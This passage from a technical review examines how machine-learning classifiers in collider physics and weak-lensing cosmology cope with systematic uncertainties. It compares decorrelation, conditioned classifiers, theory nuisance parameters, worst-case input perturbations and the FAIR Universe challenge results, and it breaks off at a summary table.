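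Another warning sign is a nuisance parameter that the fit determines much more precisely than its calibration did. The expected uncertainty on the jet energy scale was 0.60 times the calibration uncertainty with INFERNO and 0.91 times with cross-entropy. Simpson and Heinrich suggest adding a loss term that penalises constraints this tight, which would reduce the expected precision somewhat but protect against a poor model.

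### Networks that report their own confidence

Researchers also use "uncertainty-aware" for networks that attach an uncertainty to each prediction, such as Bayesian neural networks. *Fair Universe Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* (Chakkappai, Bhimji and colleagues, 2025) lists these as a separate family from losses based on the final measurement. A Bayesian network learns a distribution over its weights instead of single values. The resulting spread in its predictions shows how well the training data determined the learned function.

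That spread shrinks as the training set grows, but a systematic shift does not. CMS assigns no uncertainty to the trained network, because once its weights are fixed, the network is a formula for sorting events into bins. The uncertainty is in the predicted number of events in each bin.

One could also train a conditioned classifier with an uncertainty-aware loss. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two approaches as complementary and leave combining them to future work.

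## Shifts that nobody has modelled

Every remedy that varies a nuisance parameter needs someone to supply the variation, and training then protects the classifier against shifts of that form. Users usually also want protection against the real difference between simulation and data, whose form nobody knows.

### From the supplied shift to the real one

The argument that the protection carries over has three steps:

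1. The supplied variations, such as the difference between two simulators, stand in for the unknown difference between simulation and reality.
2. Tests show that the classifier's performance changes little under these variations.
3. Its performance will therefore change little in reality.

The third step assumes that a classifier that responds weakly to the stand-in also responds weakly to the real difference. This is plausible if the classifier was not trained against the stand-in, because a classifier that relies on fine patterns will tend to respond to both. But training against the stand-in selects for a weak response to that one variation, so the test in step 2 then reveals little about the response to other variations.

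In the two-feature example, suppose two simulators differ by a drift of 1 in x₁, while reality differs from the first simulator by 0.5 in both features. The ordinary classifier has an error of 7.9% on the first simulator and 12.8% on the second. Its error in reality is also 12.8%, so the difference between the simulators happens to match the increase in error from the first simulator to reality. The decorrelated classifier uses only x₂, so its error is 15.9% on both simulators. Comparing them suggests no uncertainty, but the classifier's error in reality is 18.8%.

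Step 1 is often doubtful as well. *Theoretical modeling of QCD radiation in off-shell Higgs production through gluon fusion* (2025) compares two common ways to estimate the uncertainty: varying the parameters within a simulator and switching between three simulators. Varying the parameters gave the larger uncertainty for the mass of the four leptons but the smaller one for their transverse momentum, so neither method's estimate reliably bounds the other's.

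Simulators can also agree with each other and still be wrong if they leave out the same terms. Delorme, Earnshaw and colleagues (2026), in *QED corrections to e⁺e⁻→π⁺π⁻(γ) with amplitude-level resummation*, used two independent programs, KKMC and Sherpa, to calculate how often electron–positron collisions produce a pair of pions. For collisions at 10 GeV with an energetic photon, the first-order results of the two programs differed by only 0.03%. Adding the second-order terms that both calculations had left out lowered both results by about 10%.

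### Decorrelating from a stand-in

Ghosh and Nachman tested the inference by keeping a third simulator out of training. Their classifier used seven summary quantities to distinguish W boson jets from ordinary jets. They trained one version on Pythia jets alone and another on both Pythia and Herwig jets, the latter with an adversary that predicted the simulator from the classifier's score and the jet's true class.

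With the threshold set to accept 10% of W jets, the ordinary classifier's background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Adversarial decorrelation reduced this difference to about 20%, but the difference between Pythia and Sherpa, the third simulator, hardly changed. An analyst with only Pythia and Herwig would have halved the stated uncertainty, even though the classifier was hardly more robust to a change from Pythia to Sherpa. The decorrelated classifier also rejected less background.

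Their second case concerns a continuous variation. Physicists calculate collision rates as a series in powers of a small coupling and stop after a few terms. As in the proton study, they usually estimate the missing terms by halving and doubling arbitrary energy scales. Ghosh and Nachman trained a classifier on leading-order simulation to separate single top quarks from W bosons produced with jets. They then compared the scale variations with a next-to-leading-order simulation of the top quarks.

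At 10% signal efficiency, the ordinary classifier let through about one in 75 background events, and its background rejection was about 15% lower on the next-order simulation. Decorrelating the classifier from the scale at least halved the uncertainty band, but it also roughly halved the background rejection, and the gap to the next-order simulation stayed the same or grew.

Tackmann (2024) argues in *Beyond Scale Variations* that the gap to the next order may be small by luck, so it is at best a rough lower limit on the true uncertainty. This makes the result worse for decorrelation, because the narrowed band fell well short of even that limit.

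Ghosh and Nachman conclude that analysts should not decorrelate from theory uncertainties until they know all the nuisance parameters. Adding Sherpa to the training would not solve this, because some other variation would always remain outside the training set. They extend the warning to other uncertainty-aware methods, and the CMS authors caution about badly modelled uncertainties for the same reason.

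Despite the two examples, a pair of simulators may sometimes bracket a third. In *Performance versus Resilience in Modern Quark-Gluon Tagging*, Butter, Dillon and colleagues (2022) trained a tagger on each of the three simulators and tested each tagger on all three. The table gives the AUC.

| Test jets | Trained on Pythia | Trained on Sherpa | Trained on Herwig |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.900 | 0.893 | 0.886 |
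| Sherpa | 0.856 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Herwig | 0.804 | 0.820 | 0.833 |

Here Sherpa lies between the other two, and the test jets matter much more than the training jets. The simulators disagree mainly about the number of particles in gluon jets, which is also the best feature for recognising them, so decorrelation would remove most of the tagger's power. Butter and colleagues instead propose a classifier with an extra input that varies smoothly from Pythia to Herwig, and they use calibration data to choose its best value. This keeps the useful feature, but the classifier can only represent real jets that fall near the range between the two simulators.

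### Splitting theory uncertainties into true parameters

The warning would lose much of its force if physicists could list the real sources of theory uncertainty. Tackmann's proposal does this for truncated series. Write a prediction as

f = f₀ + f₁α + f₂α² + …,

where α is the coupling, and suppose that only f₀ and f₁ are known. Doubling or halving the scale amounts to changing α slightly. For the strong force, the resulting estimate of the missing term is about 0.85f₁α², which contains no information about f₂. If f₁ is 0.1 and f₂ is 5, the estimate is too small by a factor of about 60. *Perturbative QCD* (2025), a review, gives Higgs production as a real case in which the leading-order band is a very poor guide to the missing terms.

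Tackmann replaces the scale with a theory nuisance parameter θ, which stands for the missing coefficient itself:

f = f₀ + f₁α + θα².

In practice the coefficient may have several components or depend on the event's features, so describing it takes several parameters. Each has a true value that a future calculation could find. Predictions that depend on the same missing ingredient share the same θ, which fixes how their errors are correlated. The correlation matters when errors are supposed to cancel. If two predictions each have an uncertainty of 10%, the uncertainty of their ratio is 1% at a correlation of 99.5% but 2% at 98%.

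A fit can legitimately profile θ because the data can provide evidence for its true value. Tackmann calls the widespread practice of profiling scale variations a mistake because the arbitrary scale has no true value.

Theory nuisance parameters are already used in important measurements. The theoretical model in CMS's precise measurement of the W boson's mass is based on them, and *Theory Uncertainties in the Extraction of αₛ from Drell-Yan* (2025) applies them to measuring the strength of the strong force. Other physicists are more cautious, and *The Drell-Yan Process at NNLL′+NNLO using Rapidity Dependent Jet Vetoes* (2025) uses a simplified version of them only to check a conventional estimate.

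A list of such parameters can still be incomplete. Delorme and colleagues built these parameters into both of their programs and examined the asymmetry in the directions of positive and negative pions. Their first list gave an uncertainty 10 to 100 times smaller than the next correction, because no parameter on it treated the two charges differently. After they added one that did, the uncertainty covered the correction at every energy when they treated pions as points inside the quantum loops, but not always when they used a more realistic description.

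The proposal does not yet cover the uncertainty in Ghosh and Nachman's first example. Simulators describe the formation of jets with a parton shower, in which quarks and gluons repeatedly split, followed by hadronisation, in which they turn into observable particles. Tackmann notes that nobody knows, even in principle, the structure of the expansion behind parton showers. Hadronisation relies on models instead of a series expansion. *Theoretical and phenomenological aspects of the Electroweak physics WG studies* (2026), prepared for the European particle physics strategy, still lists comparing models among the usual ways to assess such effects. *Observation of an excess at the top quark pair production threshold* (2026) likewise estimates its shower-model uncertainty from one alternative sample made with Herwig.

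Physicists have made these comparisons more specific. Switching from Pythia to Herwig changes the shower and the hadronisation at once. *Accuracy versus precision in boosted top tagging with the ATLAS detector* separates the two effects for background jets by comparing two showers within Herwig and two hadronisation models within Sherpa. *Reweighting Underlying Event and Colour Reconnection parameter variations in Sherpa* (2026) presents a way to vary more of a simulator's parameters by reweighting events instead of running new simulations. Varying these parameters allows finer tests but cannot reveal an error in the form of the model.

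### Changes hidden within the measured uncertainties

An experiment with well-measured uncertainties may still check only part of the information a classifier uses. Analysts typically compare real and simulated distributions one feature at a time and perhaps look at pairwise correlations. Flek and colleagues, in their 2026 study of hidden systematics, searched for changes that pass these checks but still alter a network's decisions.

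They gave each feature an uncertainty σᵢ proportional to its size: 2% for transverse momentum and 0.1% for angles in two of their three tasks. No feature could move by more than 3σᵢ. Within these limits, the search changed each event by Δᵢ to increase

classification loss − λ₁χ² − λ₂⟨(Δᵢ/σᵢ)²⟩.

The χ² term measures how far the perturbed sample's single-feature distributions have moved from the originals. The last term penalises large changes and shifts of the whole sample in one direction. The search took 15 or 20 small steps, each following the sign of the gradient. The resulting perturbations look like small measurement errors scattered around zero, but the algorithm set their directions event by event.

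The three tasks used increasingly large networks:

- A network with about 7,000 parameters separated top-quark pairs from pairs of W bosons using 12 summary features.
- A graph network with about 100,000 parameters separated quark jets from gluon jets using up to 50 particle tracks.
- A transformer with about 400,000 parameters judged from an event's tracks whether the missing transverse energy exceeded 60 GeV.

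The perturbations changed 2–3% of the networks' decisions. The table gives the signal efficiency before and after perturbation. Each network's threshold was set to match the background rejection of the simple cuts.

| Task | Network | Simple cuts | Network retrained on both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top pairs or W pairs | 60.0% → 58.0% | 39.4% → 39.4% | 60.3% → 61.4% |
| Quark or gluon jets | 79.4% → 78.1% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 80.6% → 80.2% |
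| Missing energy | 49.0% → 48.0% | 40.5% → 40.1% | 48.0% → 48.8% |

Retraining on a mixture of original and perturbed events removed the drop, with little or no decline in performance on the original events. The smallest network had the largest drop, which Flek and colleagues attribute to its reliance on a few dominant features. But the three networks had different tasks and inputs, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

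The comparison with simple cuts is biased towards the cuts, because Flek and colleagues tested them on events perturbed to fool the network. An attack designed against the cuts could also have moved events across their thresholds. Even with this advantage, the cuts were not clearly more robust for quark and gluon jets, where the drop was 0.8 ± 0.5 points for the cuts and 1.3 ± 0.3 for the network. The retrained networks had a similar advantage, because they faced perturbations designed against the original network rather than against themselves.

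### What a worst case says about likely cases

Flek and colleagues describe the drop as an envelope within their assumed uncertainties, not as a bias to expect in nature. How far the actual bias differs from that envelope depends on whether real errors could line up with the network's weaknesses.

The two-feature example gives a sense of the difference. Suppose each feature has an uncertainty of 0.1.

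| Perturbation | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 7.9% |
| Independent random noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 8.0% |
| Both features drift up by 0.1 in every example | 8.1% |
| Each feature moves by 0.1 in the most damaging direction for each example | 10.2% |

Like the earlier attacks on x₁, the last perturbation does more damage because it can depend on each example's true class. The gap also grows with the number of features. If a score weights d features equally, aligned errors move it √d times as far as independent errors of the same size typically do. That factor is about 3.5 for 12 features and about 17 for 300.

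A worst-case test is therefore most informative when it finds nothing, because if a thorough search within the right limits cannot degrade the classifier's performance, a likely shift within those limits cannot either. If the search does find a harmful shift, it identifies a weakness but does not give the probability that such a shift will occur in real data. Adding the full drop in performance to an error budget as one standard deviation would treat an extreme case as a typical one. The test also does not cover shifts outside its limits, such as a detector fault that moves a feature by ten times its stated uncertainty.

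### Comparing whole samples

An analyst who cannot list the possible shifts can still look for signs that one has occurred. In a classifier two-sample test, the analyst trains a new classifier to tell simulated inputs from real ones. If the two distributions are identical, the new classifier's expected accuracy on fresh examples is 50%.

In the two-feature example with a drift of 1, the rule "x₁ − x₂ is above ½" separates drifted from nominal examples with 64% accuracy. A test set of 100 examples of each kind would usually be enough to detect the drift, since chance would give 50% with a standard error of 3.5 points. But the rule does equally well if x₂ has drifted down instead, so the test detects a change without identifying its cause. It can also flag a change that does not affect the original classifier's output.

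The test is weak when a shift affects only a few events. In the earlier case, moving 0.1% of the background added as many events to the signal-rich bins as the entire signal. Even a perfect test could reach an accuracy of only about 50.05% on that shift, and it would take about nine million test events for that accuracy to be three standard errors above chance.

A result near 50% may also mean that the new classifier failed to detect a real difference. Flek and colleagues trained one to separate original from perturbed top-pair events and took its AUC of 0.495 ± 0.002 as evidence that the samples were indistinguishable. But the perturbations lowered the original network's AUC from 0.842 to 0.815, so the inputs must have changed in at least one class. If the change was split evenly between the classes and the scores were roughly Gaussian, the original network's score alone would have separated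 the two samples with an AUC of about 0.52. Either most of the change was in the other class, or the new classifier missed it. Pooling the classes can hide such a change, because the perturbations push signal and background scores in opposite directions. Analysts should therefore also compare the distributions of the original classifier's score, separately for each class where they can.

Control samples make this possible in real data. They are events whose class is known fairly well from other information. ATLAS, for example, measures the scale factors of its top taggers on events rich in top-quark pairs. In every momentum range measured, the difference between the baseline tagger's real and simulated efficiency stayed within the uncertainty estimated from simulated variations. The listed variations were thus adequate in that case, but the check did not cover the more powerful taggers.

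A control sample misses any shift that does not occur in it. The ATLAS measurement covered jets with transverse momenta from 350 to 1,000 GeV, so it could not reveal a fault that appears only at higher momenta. Each tagger also needs its own measurement, which ATLAS describes as a bottleneck.

### An energy score for single events

Some methods instead score each event separately for how unusual it looks. *Probabilistic Energy-Based Neural Networks for Uncertainty-Aware Collider Data Analyses* (Ramos, Hammad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a network that both classifies events and gives them such a score. A competition on gravitational lensing, discussed in the next section, makes detection a separate task.

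The network turns an event x into a short list of numbers f(x), and each class y has a reference point e_y in the same space. The energy is the squared distance between them:

E(x, y) = |f(x) − e_y|².

The classifier predicts the class with the lower energy and uses that energy, S(x), to measure how unusual the event is. The user sets a threshold that, for example, 99% of ordinary events fall below, and flags everything above it, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 1%. Ramos and colleagues also interpret the 1% as an estimate of contamination by unusual events, but contamination depends on how many such events exist and how many of them fall below the threshold.

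The paper's first test of detection used artificial data with 20 features, half of which carried no information about the class. A table gives an AUC of 0.993 for detecting unusual events, but the text describes perfect separation. The task was easy either way. The uninformative features had a standard deviation of 0.1 in ordinary events, but in unusual events their mean was 4 units away and their standard deviation was 4. Flagging values of just one of these features that lie more than three standard deviations from its mean in ordinary events would catch about 96% of the unusual events.

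The second test used simulated Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons, with an unknown tau energy scale z. Ramos and colleagues compared their network with the conditioned classifier of Ghosh and colleagues by fitting the signal strength μ at z = 0.8, 1.0 and 1.1. They trained the network first and then adjusted a constant β in the score

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[E(x, background) − E(x, signal)])).

Choosing β to minimise cross-entropy gave β = 1.03 and a fit close to that of the conditioned classifier. Choosing it to keep the signal histogram as stable as possible across z gave β = 0.59 and the narrowest curve for μ at all three values of z. The advantage was clear at z = 1.0 and small at z = 0.8. The paper describes the results as on par with earlier methods.

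This improvement is not evidence that the energy detects shifts. Changing β doesn't change how events are ranked, so it has the same effect on the histogram as moving the bin edges of an ordinary classifier. Ramos and colleagues do not report testing whether S(x) flags Higgs events with a shifted energy scale.

The training loss does not require it to do so either. The loss depends only on the difference between the two energies and, as they show, equals ordinary cross-entropy. In the Higgs test, f(x) has four components and the reference points are (−1, −1, −1, −1) and (1, 1, 1, 1). The difference in energy is then four times the sum of the components, so the loss depends on f(x) only through that sum. For a signal event, the loss is lower at (3, 3, 3, 3), which has an energy of 16, than at the signal point itself, which has an energy of 0. An event that the network classifies with great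 confidence can therefore have high energy.

A better-designed distance score would still miss small systematic shifts, because each event still looks ordinary on its own. Suppose a reading has a standard deviation of 1 and the threshold flags the most extreme 1% of values. A drift of 0.1 raises the flagged share only to 1.04%. In 10,000 readings, that is about 104 flags instead of 100, a difference well within random variation. The same drift moves the average of those readings by ten standard errors, so a test on the average would detect it.

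## Tests with a known, simulated shift

In a simulation, the experimenter chooses both the size of the shift and the true answer, and can therefore count how often a method's intervals contain the truth and compare several methods on the same problem. But the same program usually shifts both the training data and the test data, so these tests usually measure how well a method handles an unknown z when its model of z's effect is correct.

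### Four classifiers in the same fit

Ghosh and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained four classifiers: nominal, augmented, adversarially decorrelated and conditioned. They then used each one in a histogram fit of the signal strength μ, profiling z in the fit.

One test used the rotating Gaussians. The signal has its mean at (cos z, sin z), the background at the opposite point of the circle, and both have a standard deviation of 0.7. Ghosh and colleagues trained the nominal classifier on data at 45 degrees and the others on data at 21 angles between 0 and 90 degrees. The other test used simulated Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons, with z as the tau energy scale. For this test, they also trained benchmark networks at z = 0.8 and z = 1.1 to show how well an ordinary classifier could perform if z were known.

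They published likelihood curves for μ without numerical widths, so the table gives the results in words.

| Test data | Nominal | Augmented | Decorrelated | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussians at 45° | Ideal | Somewhat weaker | Somewhat weaker | Ideal |
| Gaussians at 90° | Much weaker | Much weaker | Much weaker | Best |
| Higgs, z = 1.0 | Ideal | Slightly weaker | Slightly weaker | Ideal |
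| Higgs, z = 0.8 and 1.1 | Weaker | Curve only | Curve only | Ideal |

Only the conditioned classifier kept its precision away from the nominal value, just as it kept its AUC of 0.978 at 90 degrees. The conclusions also held when Ghosh and colleagues replaced the assumed constraint on the angle with a simulated calibration measurement, and when they doubled the true μ in the Higgs test.

The Gaussian test is unusually unfavorable to decorrelation because a score that is exactly independent of z within each class cannot separate the classes. The average of any bounded function under a Gaussian is an analytic function of the Gaussian's mean, and an analytic function that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. Therefore, if a score's distribution for signal does not change between 0 and 90 degrees, it is the same at every angle. The background at angle z is the signal at z + 180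 degrees, so its scores have that distribution too.

The adversary in this test was also limited, because it minimised a squared error and so could learn only the average angle for each score. The ideal augmented classifier treats angles above and below 45 degrees alike, which makes that average 45 degrees for every score. An ideal adversary of this kind would therefore not have changed the augmented classifier at any value of the penalty weight λ. An adversary that predicts a full distribution of z, like the one Louppe and colleagues used, could have detected that the scores are less extreme at 0 and 90 degrees. The weak result for decorrelation is therefore partly due to this adversary, which Ghosh and colleagues tuned very little apart from λ.

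The Higgs comparison also has limits. It involves only one nuisance parameter, and a scale of 0.8 is a very large error for an instrument whose scale physicists may know to 1%. The nominal network was wider than the others, with 512 nodes per layer instead of 64.

The most important limitation is that Ghosh and colleagues used the same simulated events for the predicted histograms and the "observed" data, because the sample was too small to divide into three. The prediction therefore matches the observation exactly at the true μ and z. The test can compare the widths of the curves, but it cannot reveal a biased estimate or an interval that contains the true value too rarely.

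### Why a plain network was hard to beat

A group that included two organisers of the later FAIR Universe competitions had already found that several remedies gave no improvement on Higgs data. Estrade, Germain and colleagues (2018), in *Systematics aware learning*, measured μ by counting the events above a threshold and subtracting the nominal background. The relative error on μ is

σ_μ/μ = √(σ_stat² + σ_syst²),

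with

σ_stat = √(s₀ + b₀)/s₀ and σ_syst = (s_z + b_z − s₀ − b₀)/s₀.

Here s and b are the numbers of signal and background events above the threshold, at the nominal scale (subscript 0) or after the shift (subscript z). No fit adjusts z, so the error includes the full effect of the shift.

Besides augmentation and adversarial decorrelation, they tested tangent propagation, which uses prior knowledge of how a shift changes each example. It adds the penalty

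λ⟨(∂f/∂z)²⟩,

where f is the score and the derivative describes how an event's score changes as z changes. To estimate how a shift moves the inputs, the user compares an event with a slightly shifted copy. This needs less data than augmentation, because the training examples themselves stay nominal. But it is a stricter demand than decorrelation. It asks for every event's score to stay the same, while decorrelation allows individual scores to change as long as their distribution does not.

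All networks had the same three hidden layers of 120 nodes, and the tau energy scale in the test data was 3% too high. The table shows each method's lowest error at any threshold, averaged over 12 random divisions of the data.

| Training method | Lowest σ_μ/μ |
|---|---|
| Nominal data only | 2.37 ± 0.40 |
| Shifted data, same amount | 3.56 ± 0.59 |
| Shifted data, six times as much | 3.49 ± 0.54 |
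| Tangent propagation | 2.55 ± 0.44 |
| Adversarial decorrelation | 2.29 ± 0.34 |

Adversarial decorrelation outperformed nominal training, but by much less than the variation between divisions. Augmentation reduced the systematic error at most thresholds, but near the best threshold its larger statistical error outweighed that reduction.

The same methods did much better on handwritten digits, where the shift was a rotation. Augmentation with six times as much data gave the highest accuracy, and tangent propagation also did well. With no extra data, augmentation made the network robust to rotation but less accurate on upright digits. The methods probably did better on digits largely because rotation visibly changes each digit, whereas a 3% change in one particle's energy is small compared with the natural variation between collisions.

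In *Systematic aware learning* (2019), Estrade, Germain and colleagues repeated the Higgs comparison on a different simulated sample. This time augmentation performed about as well as the plain network, and tangent propagation came last. The ranking of the remedies therefore depended on the sample, but none of them clearly beat nominal training near the best threshold in either study.

In the follow-up, Estrade and colleagues looked for the reason the remedies had failed. One possible cause was the selection of events, which required a tau energy of at least 22 GeV. A higher energy scale pushes more events over this limit, so even a network that used only the 21 unaffected features had a systematic error. That error vanished when they removed the limit, but the remedies still did no better than the plain network, so the limit could not explain why the remedies failed.

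A more convincing explanation is that augmentation and tangent propagation made scores more stable on average over the whole sample, but not in the small region that determined the result. Minimising the error on μ requires a very pure sample, and in the 2018 test the best thresholds rejected more than about 98% of events. Estrade and colleagues suggested applying the penalty only to events likely to be selected, or minimising the error on μ directly. Uncertainty-aware losses are based on the second idea, and CMS later used them to reduce expected uncertainties by 12% to 16% in its seven-class test.

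With adversarial decorrelation, the problem was instead that a single event reveals very little about z. Even a classifier given all the inputs could distinguish nominal events from events with a 10% shift with an accuracy of at most 55%. An adversary that receives one score at a time can therefore learn almost nothing, and the network trained against it behaved like the plain one. A fit to a whole data set can use more information, since with 1,000 events an accuracy of 55% is already three standard errors above chance.

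Estrade and colleagues (2019) and Ghosh and colleagues both found that augmentation and adversarial decorrelation bring no clear gain on Higgs data near the nominal scale. The two results are not fully independent, because Ghosh and colleagues used the same simulated sample and shifted it with Estrade's software. Estrade and colleagues did not test a conditioned classifier, and the single count they used could not have determined the z that such a classifier needs.

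### The Higgs uncertainty challenge

The FAIR Universe project ran a public competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024 because researchers had tested their methods on different data sets, which made the results hard to compare. Contestants had to estimate μ for Higgs bosons decaying to tau leptons and give a 68% interval. They received the program that applies the shifts, but not the values of the six nuisance parameters in the test data. Three of these parameters change the measured features: the tau energy scale, the jet energy scale and extra noise in the missing momentum. The other three change the amount of background: the total (uncertain by 0.1%), top-quark pairs (2%) and pairs of W or Z bosons (25%).

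The final evaluation, described by Chakkappai and colleagues, consisted of 1,000 trials with 100 pseudo-experiments each. A pseudo-experiment is a simulated data set with the random fluctuations of a real one. Each trial had its own true μ. The score is

−log(average width × coverage penalty),

where the penalty is 1 for coverage near 68.27% and larger otherwise. FAIR Universe's *Higgs Uncertainty Challenge* page lists the final results.

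| Team | Coverage | Average width of interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 66.8% | 0.460 | −0.582 |
| IBRAHIME | 67.0% | 0.497 | −0.576 |
| HZUME | 66.6% | 0.813 | −2.165 |

Based on interval width alone, the scores would have been 0.78, 0.70 and 0.21, so imperfect coverage lowered all three considerably. HEPHY's intervals were about 8% narrower than IBRAHIME's, but its coverage was slightly worse and its score was marginally lower. The organisers could not reliably rank the two when they resampled the results, so they declared a tie.

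### How the winning entries worked

HEPHY, a team of eight from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna, used machine learning to model how the nuisance parameters change the data, and then fitted μ without a histogram. ATLAS and the proton-structure study took the same general approach in their event-by-event fits. The challenge suits this approach well because three of the six parameters only rescale backgrounds, which needs no network, and the organisers' program can produce training data at any value of the other three.

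IBRAHIME was the entry of one physicist, Ibrahim Elsharkawy, and relied on contrastive normalising flows. A normalising flow is a network that converts data into a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, through steps that can be reversed. If the network maps x to u = g(x), the density at x is

p(x) = p_Gauss(g(x)) |det(∂g/∂x)|,

where the determinant accounts for how much g stretches or compresses the space around x. An ordinary flow learns the density of one sample. The contrastive version learns from signal and background together, and an adjustable constant controls how strongly it favours signal-like over background-like events.

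Slides from FAIR Universe and a summary in *Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* outline the rest of the method:

1. Train a classifier with the help of the flow, on data simulated at many settings of the nuisance parameters.
2. Sort the scores of the observed events into a histogram and find the μ with the highest likelihood.
3. Convert this estimate into an interval with a Neyman construction, which uses simulated experiments to find how the estimate scatters at each true μ.

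Suppose the estimate is 1.2, which lies within the central 68% of simulated estimates for every true μ between 0.95 and 1.45. The interval is then 0.95 to 1.45. This procedure does not rely on the large-sample rule for reading an interval off the likelihood curve, but it gives correct coverage only if the simulated experiments include the right shifts.

The third-placed entry, by Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University, combined features aggregated from decision trees with a classifier over bins and a quantile regressor. A quantile regressor learns to predict chosen percentiles directly, such as the 16th and 84th, which bound a 68% interval. The entry's coverage was nearly as good as the winners', but its intervals were 77% wider than HEPHY's. Because the three entries differ in their features, networks and statistical methods, we cannot tell from the competition which component caused the difference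 in results.

### A later result on the same data

*Higgs Signal Strength Estimation with Machine Learning under Systematic Uncertainties* comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Two of its three authors belonged to the HEPHY team. Each training round used every event at 100 random settings of the three nuisance parameters that change features, and training minimised the average loss. The paper calls this decorrelation, but it is augmentation in this report's terms because the loss contains no penalty for dependence on z.

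In 50,000 pseudo-experiments, the augmented network's intervals for μ had an average width of 0.634 and a coverage of 67.0%. The same network trained on nominal data gave a width of 0.897 and a coverage of 65.2%. These results don't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the two fits also used different methods to predict the histograms at intermediate values of z. The augmented network's fit interpolated between 11,849 simulated settings, while the nominal network's fit used a quadratic curve through ten.

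Other measurements in the paper suggest that interpolation accounts for much of the difference. Augmentation barely changed the classifier. It raised the AUC from 0.888 to 0.890 and reduced the average movement of the scores under the shifts by only 1% for signal and 4% for the main background. By contrast, reducing the grid to 1,701 settings widened the augmented network's intervals from 0.634 to 0.690. A fit with the nominal network and the full grid would settle the question, but the paper does not report one.

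The paper also shows that score stability does not guarantee good classification. A variant that used only the features affected by the shifts had the most stable scores for signal and the main background, but its AUC was only 0.844.

The intervals of 0.634 are wider than those of both competition winners, though the tests were not identical. The paper suggests that HEPHY gained precision by avoiding a histogram. That cannot fully explain the difference, because IBRAHIME also used a histogram and had narrower intervals of 0.497.

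Interval widths in this test also depend on the allowed range of μ. The fit restricted μ to between 0 and 3, which cut off intervals near the ends. The average width was 0.71 at a true μ of 1.8, but 0.56 at 0.3 and 0.52 at 2.7. An experiment without these firm limits would not get this extra precision.

### The lensing challenge

The next FAIR Universe competition concerned weak gravitational lensing. Matter between the Earth and distant galaxies bends the galaxies' light and slightly distorts their apparent shapes. Astronomers use these distortions to map the matter. Contestants had to estimate parameters from one noisy map instead of classifying it. The parameters were Ω_m, the density of matter in the universe, and S₈, which measures how strongly the matter clumps together. Contestants also had to estimate the uncertainty of each.

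*FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and the results. The training set covers only 101 cosmologies (pairs of values for Ω_m and S₈) because simulating each one takes about 20,000 hours of processor time. Each cosmology has 256 maps, and every map has its own random values of three nuisance parameters. Two describe how black holes and star formation alter the distribution of matter on small scales, and one describes an error in the galaxies' estimated distances.

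The score is

−average of Σ [(θ̂ − θ)²/σ̂² + log σ̂² + 1000(θ̂ − θ)²],

where the sum runs over the two parameters, θ is the true value, θ̂ the estimate and σ̂ its stated uncertainty. The first term penalises errors that are large compared with the stated uncertainty, the second penalises large stated uncertainties, and the third penalises large errors whatever the stated uncertainty. If errors and stated uncertainties both shrink by 10%, the first two terms raise the score by about 0.4. On the public test data, a traditional analysis of how matter clumps on different scales scored 4.6, and a simple neural network scored 8.7.

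The leading teams scored above 11, with quite different networks:

- Shubhojit averaged five small networks of about 472,000 parameters each. The training loss had a separate weight for each term, which made it possible to balance accuracy against stated uncertainty.
- The Transatlantic Dream Team first trained a network of 24 million parameters on 100,000 cheap approximate maps covering 10,000 cosmologies. A second model had corrected these maps pixel by pixel to resemble the challenge data more closely.
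- THUML combined 16 models, most of which used both the map and summary statistics that cosmologists had designed by hand.
- Cmbagent used software agents based on language models to propose and write much of its analysis. It averaged ten small networks and added statistics that describe the texture of the map.

Several teams also flipped or shifted the maps and added fresh noise at every training step, which gave them more varied training examples from a small set of simulations. Dai and colleagues identify data augmentation, ensembles of compact networks and hand-designed features as important.

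### Why the ranking changed on new cosmologies

The organisers tested the finalists on 6,000 new maps from the 101 training cosmologies and on 4,020 maps from ten new cosmologies.

| Team | Score on training cosmologies | Score on new cosmologies | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cmbagent | 11.703 | Outside the top six | – |
| Transatlantic Dream Team | 11.654 | 10.988 | −0.666 |
| Shubhojit | 11.599 | 11.361 | −0.238 |
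| THUML | 11.519 | 11.051 | −0.467 |

Shubhojit had the highest average score. Some of the drop may be due to the parameter values of the ten new cosmologies, since some values are harder to estimate than others. But this affects every team, so the differences between their drops are more informative.

Dai and colleagues attribute the changed ranking to overfitting. The public leaderboard used new maps from the same 101 cosmologies as the training data. A method could therefore raise its public score by moving its estimates towards the nearest of these cosmologies, which makes estimates worse for a cosmology between them. The starting kit also encouraged contestants to hold out some of the nuisance settings for validation instead of whole cosmologies, so their own checks did not reveal the problem. Cmbagent followed this advice and did not expect the overlap. The Transatlantic Dream Team's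 drop suggests that early training on 10,000 cosmologies offers limited protection if the final training uses only 101.

The organisers checked the rankings by resampling individual maps, but maps from one cosmology are not independent tests of performance on new cosmologies. The effective sample size for that performance is closer to ten than to 4,020. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the five teams ranked below Shubhojit on the new cosmologies as tied. They have prepared a larger test set with 82 new cosmologies.

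The stated uncertainties were more reliable than the rankings. For the leading entries, coverage ranged from 64.5% to 72.3% on both old and new cosmologies, close to the target of 68.3%. The methods handled new values of the three nuisance parameters well, but those values came from the same distributions and the same simulation program as in training. The test therefore doesn't show how the methods would handle an effect that the simulation leaves out.

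### The detection phase

A separate phase of the lensing challenge addresses effects missing from the training simulations. Dai and colleagues explain that some of the test maps come from simulations with different physical assumptions. Contestants receive no examples of these maps and no information about what changed. They must give each map a score that rises with their confidence that it comes from outside the training distribution.

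The organisers then set 100 thresholds, at which between 0.1% and 5% of ordinary maps raise a false alarm, and average the share of altered maps detected across them. The thresholds are spaced logarithmically, so low false-alarm rates count heavily. Random guessing would score about 0.013.

A shift may be easier to detect here than in particle collisions. One map has about 250,000 pixels, so a small change to all of them can be visible in a single example. Submissions were due to stay open until October 2026. Dai and colleagues' paper on the first phase describes the detection phase as ongoing and gives no results for it.

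### The methods side by side

In every completed test below, the training simulations and the test data came from the same model of the shift.

| Method | Information needed | Result | Main weakness |
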